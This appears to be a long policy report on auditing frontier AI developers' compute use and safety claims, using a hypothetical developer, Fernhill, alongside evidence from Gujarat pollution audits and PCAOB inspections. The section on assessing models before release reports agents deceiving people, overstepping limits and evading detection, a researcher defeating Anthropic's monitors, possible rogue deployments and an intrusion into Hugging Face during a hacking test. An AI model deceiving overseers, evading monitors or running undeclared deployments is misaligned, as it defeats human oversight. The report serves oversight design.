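The auditors and Fernhill begin by writing down the claims to test and what result would count as a failure for each. One claim might be that the run used no more than 10^26 FLOP. If the workload records are accurate to within 1 per cent, a measured total of 1.005 × 10^26 would not establish a breach, but 1.05 × 10^26 would. Both sides should agree on the threshold before anyone opens the records, because each will be tempted to change it once it knows the result.

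Fernhill then has to stop deleting records, including the old job logs and messages that computer systems routinely erase to save space. On the first day, Fernhill hashes the job logs, access records, messages and checkpoints that the auditors might want, joins the hashes in a Merkle tree and enters the root in the approval log. Hashing can't recover records that Fernhill erased before the auditors arrived, so the approval should require Fernhill to keep all such records from the start of the run.

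The auditors choose their samples only after that. They draw some records at random and pick others because they look risky, such as jobs that bypassed the normal queue. They can generalize to all the records only from the random sample. If they pick 20 suspicious jobs and find errors in five, it doesn't follow that a quarter of all jobs contain errors.

Staff interviews help the auditors decide where else to look. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Documents that staff wrote before they expected a review are usually the hardest to tailor to it. But a technician at Fernhill might mention that one group of racks has its own job queue, which no document lists, and the auditors can then ask for that queue's records. The auditors should interview the people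 who schedule jobs and replace chips as well as managers, each separately.

The auditors also test the systems that produce the records. They can submit a small job of their own and check that it appears in the workload records, the power readings and the next compute disclosure. If it is missing from any of them, other jobs may be missing too. With Fernhill's security team watching, they can also test whether anything stops them from starting a large job without an approval number.

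Fernhill should see a draft of the report so that it can correct factual errors, but it should have no say in the conclusions. The four standard opinions that financial auditors give would work well here. A clean opinion means that the auditors found no material problem, and a qualified one means that the accounts are sound except for a problem they name. An adverse opinion means that the accounts are unreliable. A disclaimer means that the auditors could not get enough evidence to give an opinion. Without the disclaimer, Fernhill could refuse access to a room and still receive a report that found no breach.

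Afterwards, the auditors repeat any test that Fernhill failed, instead of accepting a written promise to improve. If they revise a finding, they should publish both versions. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR published its original review, an updated one and an account of the differences.

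### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends a week reading documents and one who spends a year inside the company can both report that they found no breach. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence a finding deserves. The levels are part of their plan for frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts verify leading developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information".

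The plan covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. It applies to companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can cause harm even if nobody outside the company uses it.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
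|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | The best current practice, and a suitable baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to private information | Less of what the company tells them | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | Not yet feasible |
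| AAL-4 | The same range, in enough depth to rule out significant deception | Very little | Not yet feasible |

The evidence can include the inner workings of models, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors would get more of this evidence at higher levels. At AAL-1, Fernhill's auditors might test M-5 and read the company's summary of the run. At AAL-2, they would also expect to see the job logs behind the summary and question the people who kept them.

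Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and call for research and early trials. The technical judgement still looks right. To rule out deception by Fernhill, auditors would need chips that reliably record their own work even if the owner tries to interfere, and sensors that can monitor 100,000 accelerators without raising more false alarms than auditors can handle.

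However, a single level for the whole audit could mislead the regulator. The auditors might have excellent evidence that Fernhill trained M-5 with the approved code but only moderate evidence that it trained nothing else. It would be better to give each claim its own level, and to expect the lowest for the claim that there were no undeclared runs.

### Assessing models before release

On 14 October 2026, METR set out an approach to assessing unreleased models. It starts with a survey of recorded misbehaviour, followed by tests of whether that record understates the risk. METR had already tried both parts in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

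METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a survey of AI agents' behavior that drew on public documents, incidents that companies reported privately, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR charted how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

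A record of misbehaviour includes only what someone noticed. To find out how much Anthropic's monitoring software might miss, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company trying to defeat it. METR reports that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, found several new vulnerabilities and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, much as they read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, but this will remain true only as long as models do their difficult thinking in text that people can read.

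An incident last summer also suggests that companies' own records can lag behind events. A system running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the system's hacking ability. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026).

METR's pilot also examined "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Rogue deployments matter for an approval audit because they would use compute that Fernhill had not declared. Interviews with honest staff would not reveal one, because nobody at Fernhill would know about it, but comparing power readings with the job schedule might.

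On 15 October, Anthropic announced a deeper trial that gives a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team of six received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over the team's published risk analysis. The team can publish its conclusions freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information (Begeek, *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA*, 2026).

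The results so far suggest that giving auditors deeper access can leave readers with less to check. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked from a single internal report under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

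The extra access still seems worthwhile, because it gave METR better grounds for disagreeing with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Inspecting secrets without carrying them away

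Auditors can often examine secret material on site and take away only their conclusion. How they do this affects how much they and their readers can rely on it.

| Method | How it would work at Fernhill | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Auditors read the original files on a machine that stays in the room, and Fernhill checks their notes before they leave | Strong for the files they see, but outsiders cannot repeat the work |
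| Supervised query | Auditors write a question, Fernhill runs it on its records, and only the answer leaves | Only as good as the records and the software that searches them |
| Redaction | Auditors see everything, and Fernhill removes secrets from the public report | No weaker for the auditors, but weaker for readers |
| Test on Fernhill's machines | Auditors bring the test, and Fernhill supplies the model and hardware | Weak unless the auditors can confirm which model they tested |

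In a secure room, Fernhill's computer could display one file and report the hash of another. The auditors should therefore bring their own device, use it to hash the file they are shown and compare the result with the approval log. They can leave the device behind so that Fernhill knows they didn't use it to take data out.

A query can leak more than the developer intends. If the auditors ask for the total compute of 40 projects and then of 39 of them, they can subtract to find the compute used by the remaining one. Fernhill could prevent this by rounding every answer to the nearest 100,000 accelerator-hours. The rounding error would be at most 50,000 hours, or about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 1 per cent of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Rounding would therefore hide small projects without hiding a run that needed approval. To check that the search is complete, the auditors can first run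 a job of known size and see whether the total rises by the right amount.

Redaction does less damage if readers know where it happened. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An approval audit should require both this right to disclose and a similar table, and the regulator should receive the unredacted report.

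When auditors run tests on Fernhill's machines, they need to hash the weights to confirm that they have the right model, and keep the test questions secret from Fernhill. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI tool could read the most sensitive material and give the auditors a summary or analysis. Fernhill's auditors could test such a tool by planting a contradiction in the files and checking whether the summary mentions it.

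### How much access developers should give

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. An auditor needs compute and training information to check an approval.

Auditors also give thieves another target, and an auditor with several clients could hold secrets from all of them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it considered both near misses.

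Cost is another objection. Brundage and colleagues accept that more thorough audits cost more, and that responsible companies could fall behind competitors that don't take part.

Auditors reply that limited access leads them to examine the wrong things. Apollo Research, which does such work itself, makes this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, by which time the company may have been using it internally for months. They also learn little about the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

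For approvals, the auditors have the better argument, because a compliance finding can be as short as "the run stayed within its budget". Auditors can therefore examine almost everything on site while taking very little information away. A risk assessment has to persuade readers who may interpret the same evidence differently, which is much harder when the evidence is secret.

A company can also withdraw access that it gave voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called embedded evaluators the key step in making commitments to slow AI development verifiable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. A regulator could give auditors authority independent of the company by making access a condition of approval. If Fernhill then shut the auditors out, it would lose permission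 to continue the run.

### Models that change within weeks

If Fernhill updates M-5 every three weeks, it will have replaced the audited version twice by the end of an eight-week audit. Annual audits would also leave plenty of time for undeclared training, since Fernhill's 50,000 other chips could complete about 60 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs an AI company, compares auditing AI to testing computer chips. A test at the end of production shows only that a chip failed, but measurements along the way show which step went wrong while engineers can still act. METR likewise considers it much more promising to judge misalignment risk by assessing a whole company regularly than by assessing each model once at release.

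Brundage and colleagues would have auditors review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, respond to major events such as a release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change quickly. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and expire when they no longer held. For M-5, the auditors could tie their finding to the hash of the weights, so that it would expire automatically after any further training.

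People still have to investigate what the software detects, and few are qualified. Taylor recalls that the 2023 team was excellent but had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading laboratories. METR's team at Anthropic had six people, so ten developers would need 60 if each needed a team that size. An organisation that assigned its best six researchers to one company would have trouble finding another 54 of the same quality.

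Dividing the work of an approval audit can ease the shortage of AI specialists. Accountants can trace payments, electrical engineers can check meters, and data engineers can search job logs without knowing how to evaluate a frontier model. The AI specialists can then concentrate on the safety case, the training reruns and any discrepancy the others cannot explain.

### An audit plan for Fernhill

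Fernhill's run should end on 28 April 2027, and the company wants to start using M-5 internally on 1 August. An eight-week audit that begins on 3 May would leave the regulator five weeks to consider the report.

| Evidence | What to examine | What would trigger a deeper inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Approval log | Every entry for approval A-3, including amendments | A missing entry, or an amendment dated after the change it describes |
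| Chip registry | 373 chips at random from the 100,000, and every transfer or disposal during the run | A chip that Fernhill cannot produce or account for |
| Workload records | The 50 largest jobs outside the approved run, and 300 others at random | A training job under another label, or enough unexplained hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP |
| Training transcript | The first and last segments, and 300 random segments of 50 seconds each | A segment that fails two reruns |
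| Access records for M-5 | Every use since 28 April | Any research job that used the model |
| Payments | All spending on computing, electricity and data centres over the past year | A payment for a site that is not in the registry |
| Staff | The officer who signed the request, four job schedulers, four technicians, three researchers, two finance staff and one former employee | A specific account of an unlisted project that any record supports |

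On a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, rerunning 500-second segments would take longer than the audit, so the plan uses 50-second segments. Fernhill would therefore have to save a checkpoint every 50 seconds from the start of the run, and the regulator would have to make that a condition of approval.

The workload records need the closest attention. Fernhill's 3.8 million unexplained accelerator-hours are too few for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 6.9 million at its usual speed. But some of the 9.7 million hours recorded as idle could also have been used for work. The auditors would need power readings confirming that at least 6.6 million of those hours were idle before they could conclude that the rest, added to the unexplained hours, were too few for such a run.

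## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditors

The auditors at Fernhill might find something that would stop the company from using M-5. If Fernhill chose them, pays them and can replace them next year, they have a reason to look less carefully.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 on each audit and expects ten more audits from Fernhill if the two stay on good terms. A damaging report could cost the firm $2 million. If it has a 5 per cent chance of being caught hiding the problem, only a penalty above $40 million would make honesty more profitable (0.05 × $40 million = $2 million). Few auditors would do this calculation, and many would report honestly regardless, but the same pressure also affects smaller decisions, such as whether to ask for another week of job logs. A regulator can reduce the pressure by making an auditor's future work independent of its findings, checking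 auditors more often, or raising the penalty.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with strict formal rules for auditors. They needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the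 most common kind, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year trial at all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new four-part system and left the other 240 under the old one.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
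2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

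The researchers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Just under the limit for airborne particles, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Just under the limit for airborne particles, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

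False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change. About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most.

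Those plants had good reason to worry about accurate audits. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of plants, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Better audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

The trial tested the four changes together, so their separate effects can't be measured, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own. The new system also did not clearly increase the number of plants that filed an audit. Around 30 per cent filed none in each year, for reasons that included closure, disputes over whether the rule applied and a willingness to risk the penalty. Honest auditors make declarations more accurate but do little to get missing ones filed.

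### Applying the lessons to a few developers

The central pool would be easy to copy. Suppose 12 people audit Fernhill for eight weeks at $10,000 a week each, or $960,000 in total. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the approved run costs about $139 million, so the audit adds 0.7 per cent. The regulator could cover this by charging about 1.4 cents per approved accelerator-hour and pay the auditors a fixed fee.

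Repeat checks would also work well for AI audits. Even one audit includes hundreds of tests, so the regulator could measure an auditor's accuracy within a single audit. Suppose the auditors examine 300 job records at random and misreport ten of them. A second team that rechecks 60 of the 300 (20 per cent, as in Gujarat) has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten.

Paying auditors for accuracy is suitable only for tests with a right answer, such as a count of chips. If two teams disagree about Fernhill's safety case, the second team may be wrong. Paying the first team to match the second team's conclusion would encourage auditors to guess what their colleagues will think.

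Random assignment is the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to apply to AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, Fernhill knows in advance who might come, and could fund research at all three or hint at jobs for their staff. If one has a conflict of interest, only two remain. Random assignment would still stop Fernhill from dismissing an auditor over a bad report, which is probably its main benefit. Barring staff from moving between auditors and developers for a year or two would further protect auditors' independence, but would make auditors harder to recruit.

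An AI regulator could also look for the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors, who mostly reported pollution readings just below the limit and rarely invented very low ones. If audits of a dozen runs all found totals between 0.95 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP, the regulator should be suspicious. Honest developers might also plan their runs to finish just under a limit, so only repeat checks could show whether the audits were accurate.

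### Inspecting the financial auditors

Listed companies in the United States still pay their own auditors, but since 2002 a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected the auditors' work. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read parts of each file and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They also look for breaches of the independence rules and weaknesses in the firm's quality control.

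*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits that lacked enough evidence.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Results are worse in other parts of the market. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that they faulted 39 per cent of all the audits they inspected in 2024.

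Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so these are not error rates for auditing as a whole. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which inspectors chose 48 for their risk, 12 at random and four to study particular topics. All eight deficient audits came from the 48 chosen for risk. None of the random ones was deficient, but with a sample of only 12, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22 per cent. A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's file and public disclosures but not the company's books. An AI inspectorate should be able to enter the data centre and repeat the test, just as the engineering colleges repeated tests on site in Gujarat.

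The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 per cent to 8 per cent in a year, but the improvement may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that so large a fall would happen by chance, and calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. Between the two sets of reports, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the new board might have removed some in response. The post describes this explanation as speculation, and EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

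Outsiders can't settle the matter because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' challenges confidential. An AI inspectorate could avoid such doubts by recording a cryptographic commitment to each draft finding in the approval log before showing the finding to the audit firm. If a finding was later dropped, a court or a legislative committee could have the draft revealed and ask why.

### The White House accord

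AI auditors in the United States do not yet have an inspector of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its commitment to "four layers of controls and audits":

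1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

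The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it allows that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

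*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum standards for their own controls are not due until 31 January, so a company could hire its auditor a month before writing the standards that the auditor is supposed to test. Because the accord concerns safety controls, an auditor could also meet all its requirements without counting chips or checking the size of a training run.

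Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the most direct criticism, that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

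Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers if such rules became compulsory, but the gap in the accord is real. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that Desai's remedies do not go far enough. Auditors there already had qualifications, certificates and compulsory rotation, yet they falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of their readings. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer still has a conflict of interest after disclosing it.

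### Licensed verifiers in Congress

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, proposes a fuller system. The Commerce Department's CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hire an IVO within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. Fernhill's run would fall just outside the rule.

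To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed methods for approval. CAISI would write the rules on conflicts of interest, including disclosure of funding sources and checks on staff and leadership. It would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

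The draft would require a developer to give these auditors access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on that access. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to tell CAISI. A developer that withheld access or skipped an audit could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The rules on liability are much weaker. If a model caused a catastrophe, people could sue the licensed IVO that had audited it only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not, as a matter of law, be found to have committed wilful misconduct. A careless auditor might therefore lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

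Some legal protection may be justified, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm and insurers might refuse to cover a new one. But the developer would still choose the IVO and could choose another for the next audit. That is the main reason an IVO might be lenient, and the draft would remove most of the legal penalty for leniency. CAISI could partly offset this with its conflict-of-interest rules and its power to order an extra audit to reproduce a finding. The scheme would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, so most developers would go through only four or five audits.

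Congress has not enacted the provision, but the idea still appears in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts. However, the July text of the FRONTIER Act cut the number of audits from two a year to one.

### Comparing four designs

The choice of who appoints the auditor is separate from the choice of who pays, so a regulator can combine some of these designs.

| Design | Independence | Skill | Cost | Risk of capture |
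|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | Weak, because a harsh report can lose the client | Potentially high, but a company can also pick a weak auditor | Low for the public; competition can push fees below the cost of honest work | High, by each company |
| Regulator assigns | Good, if the company cannot dismiss the auditor | Limited to the accredited organisations | Adds staff to accredit and assign auditors | Moderate, because developers can court a small group of auditors or lobby the regulator |
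| Pooled industry fund | Modest alone, good with assignment | Good, if fees cover specialists' time | Predictable and shared across the industry | Moderate, because the largest contributors can press for lower fees |
| Government inspectors | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Hard to recruit and keep | High, with a permanent staff | Moderate, through budget cuts, political appointments and future jobs in industry |

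A pooled fund does little if companies still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors will get more work whoever pays them. If auditors are assigned but the company can still bargain over the fee, it may pay too little for a proper audit. Duflo and colleagues likewise expected each part of the Gujarat reform to depend on the others.

Government inspectors avoid both problems, and the advocacy group ARI would start with them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that there is no healthy market for private verifiers today. In the first phase of ARI's plan, the government would conduct every examination. Once there were enough accredited verifiers for a type of risk, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings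 would prompt a review. Government staff would always do some examinations themselves, to keep up their skills and check the private work.

ARI would also pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate the examiners and cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from one developer. The cap would have to be loose at first. A verifier that audits five developers for equal fees and has no other income gets 20 per cent of its income from each. A 10 per cent cap would require at least ten clients, and there may not be that many frontier developers.

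In the last phase, two verifiers for each of the five types of risk ARI lists would mean ten examinations per developer. If each examination took a team of six, a developer would need 60 examiners unless teams covered several risks. Two verifiers make most sense for judgements such as the safety case, where a disagreement is informative. For a chip count, one auditor and a 20 per cent repeat check would be cheaper and probably just as reliable.

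Fernhill's audit would work best if the regulator assigned the auditor, the auditor received a fixed fee from a pooled fund, and a small team of government inspectors repeated a fifth of the tests. The regulator would specify the assurance level, so nobody could save money by doing a shallower audit. Fernhill could object to an auditor that works for a competitor, but it would have to give its reasons in writing and could not name a replacement. The government team could begin with chip counts and meter readings, which need few AI specialists.

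This arrangement would also simplify liability. An assigned auditor has no future fees from Fernhill to protect, which largely removes the $2 million incentive to hide a problem, but it could still be offered a bribe or a job. If a concealed problem had a 20 per cent chance of coming to light, a penalty of $5 million would outweigh an inducement of up to $1 million. An insurer could cover negligence up to a fixed limit of that size, but should not cover deliberate concealment. ARI would allow some protection from lawsuits while government examiners duplicate a verifier's work, and reduce it once regulators mainly rely on the verifier. That seems better than the June draft's near-total immunity, which would apply from an IVO's first audit.

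## Running the parts together, and what to build first

Fernhill's case now has a request form, a registry, a log, several technical checks and an auditor that Fernhill did not choose. All of these produce records, which are useful only if someone compares them with each other.

### From request to final report

| Date in 2027 | Event | Record created | Who compares it with what |
|---|---|---|---|
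| 4 January | Fernhill files its request | Signed request, with a commitment in two logs | The registrar checks the 50,000 chip numbers against the registry |
| 25 January | Fernhill changes its list of data files | Signed amendment | The regulator adds it to any earlier changes |
| 15 February | Three of five agencies approve the run | Approval A-3, containing the request's hash | Witnesses check that the new log extends the old one |
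| 1 March | Training starts | Start notice and registry entry R-9 | Auditors compare the notice with the electricity company's readings |
| March and April | Training continues | Checkpoint hashes, job records and fortnightly compute reports | Auditors compare the reports with power meters and payments |
| 28 April | Training ends | Stop notice and hash of M-5's weights | The registrar links M-5 to R-9 and A-3 |
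| 3 May to 28 June | Assigned auditors do their work | Commitments to draft findings, then a signed report | Government inspectors repeat a fifth of the tests |
| By 1 August | The regulator decides on internal use | Decision tied to M-5's hash | Auditors later check access records against the decision date |

Fernhill writes most of these records itself. Outsiders supply a few, including the witnesses' signatures, the electricity company's readings, the banks' payment records and the chip makers' sales reports. If Fernhill is dishonest, the auditors depend heavily on the outside records, because a company that writes every record can make them all consistent.

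### Four failures

In the first failure, Fernhill starts a second run on its other 50,000 accelerators on 1 March and files nothing. The approval log would show no irregularities. A power meter on the half of the building that should be serving customers would give the earliest warning, perhaps within a day if simulation results hold up in practice. The next compute report might arrive only after the run had passed 10^25 FLOP.

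More frequent reports would help, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that the cost of most checks rises about in proportion to their speed. At that rate, daily reports would cost roughly 14 times as much as fortnightly ones. It would be cheaper to read the meters continuously and keep the detailed accounts fortnightly. If the second run were at an unregistered site, finding it could require months of grid analysis and visits, or a tip from an employee. Even after finding it, the regulator would not know how many copies of the model existed.

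A run that exceeds its budget should be easier to catch. If Fernhill's engineers make each chip a quarter faster, the run will reach its limit of 10^26 FLOP on 16 April. Auditors who waited for the final audit might not report the excess until late June. If each fortnightly report included the number of training steps completed, auditors could predict the breach in mid-March and warn Fernhill a month ahead. Measurement error could still hide an excess of less than 1 per cent.

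In the third case, someone changes the stored request from 50,000 accelerators to 60,000 after the run. Anyone who hashes the file and checks it against the log will see the mismatch in seconds, but unless software does this every night, nobody might check until the audit. If the log's operator changed the log itself, honest witnesses would refuse to sign its next root, probably the same day. Neither check would reveal who made the change or whether the original figure was true.

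An auditor might also overlook a breach. The government inspectors who repeat a fifth of the auditors' tests would probably notice careless errors within a couple of weeks, but they can't find a missing test by repeating the ones that were done. If the auditors never learned that one group of racks had its own job queue, inspectors who worked from the auditors' list would miss it too. The inspectors should therefore choose some of their samples themselves, starting from the registry and the power readings. If both teams missed a breach, it might be discovered only if a former employee reported it.

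### When three checks amount to one

Three checks that each miss 40 per cent of breaches will together miss 6.4 per cent (0.4³) if they are independent, but more if they share a weakness. Fernhill's auditors might read its job records, review its compute reports and run software that searches for unusual jobs. All three checks depend on the same job scheduler. If Fernhill keeps a job out of the scheduler's records, all three will miss it, so together they may still miss 40 per cent of breaches.

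Partial dependence does a lot of damage too. Suppose Fernhill falsifies the shared records in 20 per cent of breaches, so that every check fails, and each check independently misses 25 per cent of the rest. Each check still misses 40 per cent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). The chance that all three miss a breach is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.21

That is more than three times the 6.4 per cent from the simple calculation. Adding ten more checks of the same kind would not bring it below 20 per cent.

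A regulator can test whether two checks miss the same violations by working with Fernhill's security team to stage some. If each check misses 20 of 50 staged violations and the checks are independent, about eight should get past both. If 18 get past both, the second check adds very little.

Baker and colleagues offer a way to design checks that fail for different reasons. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, confirming that it followed the rules, looking for undeclared work in known data centres, and looking for hidden data centres. They describe six "layers", each with a method for all four tasks and each resting largely on its own assumptions.

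| Layer | Source of evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Records that the chip signs | A flaw in the chip, or a dishonest supplier |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips | Unmonitored cables, or traffic the auditors cannot decode |
| Sensors outside the chip, with reruns | Power use and repeated calculations | Violations small enough to fit within the measurement error |
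| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report | A small, loyal group that keeps the secret |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff who can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Good counterintelligence |

The layers still share some weaknesses. Network taps and outside sensors both need secure computers to analyse what they record, so a flaw in those computers could disable both. Whistleblowing and interviews are both less effective when fewer people know about a project. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, but a company could involve far fewer people in a secret run.

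Some layers also strengthen others. For example, tampering with thousands of chips requires technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

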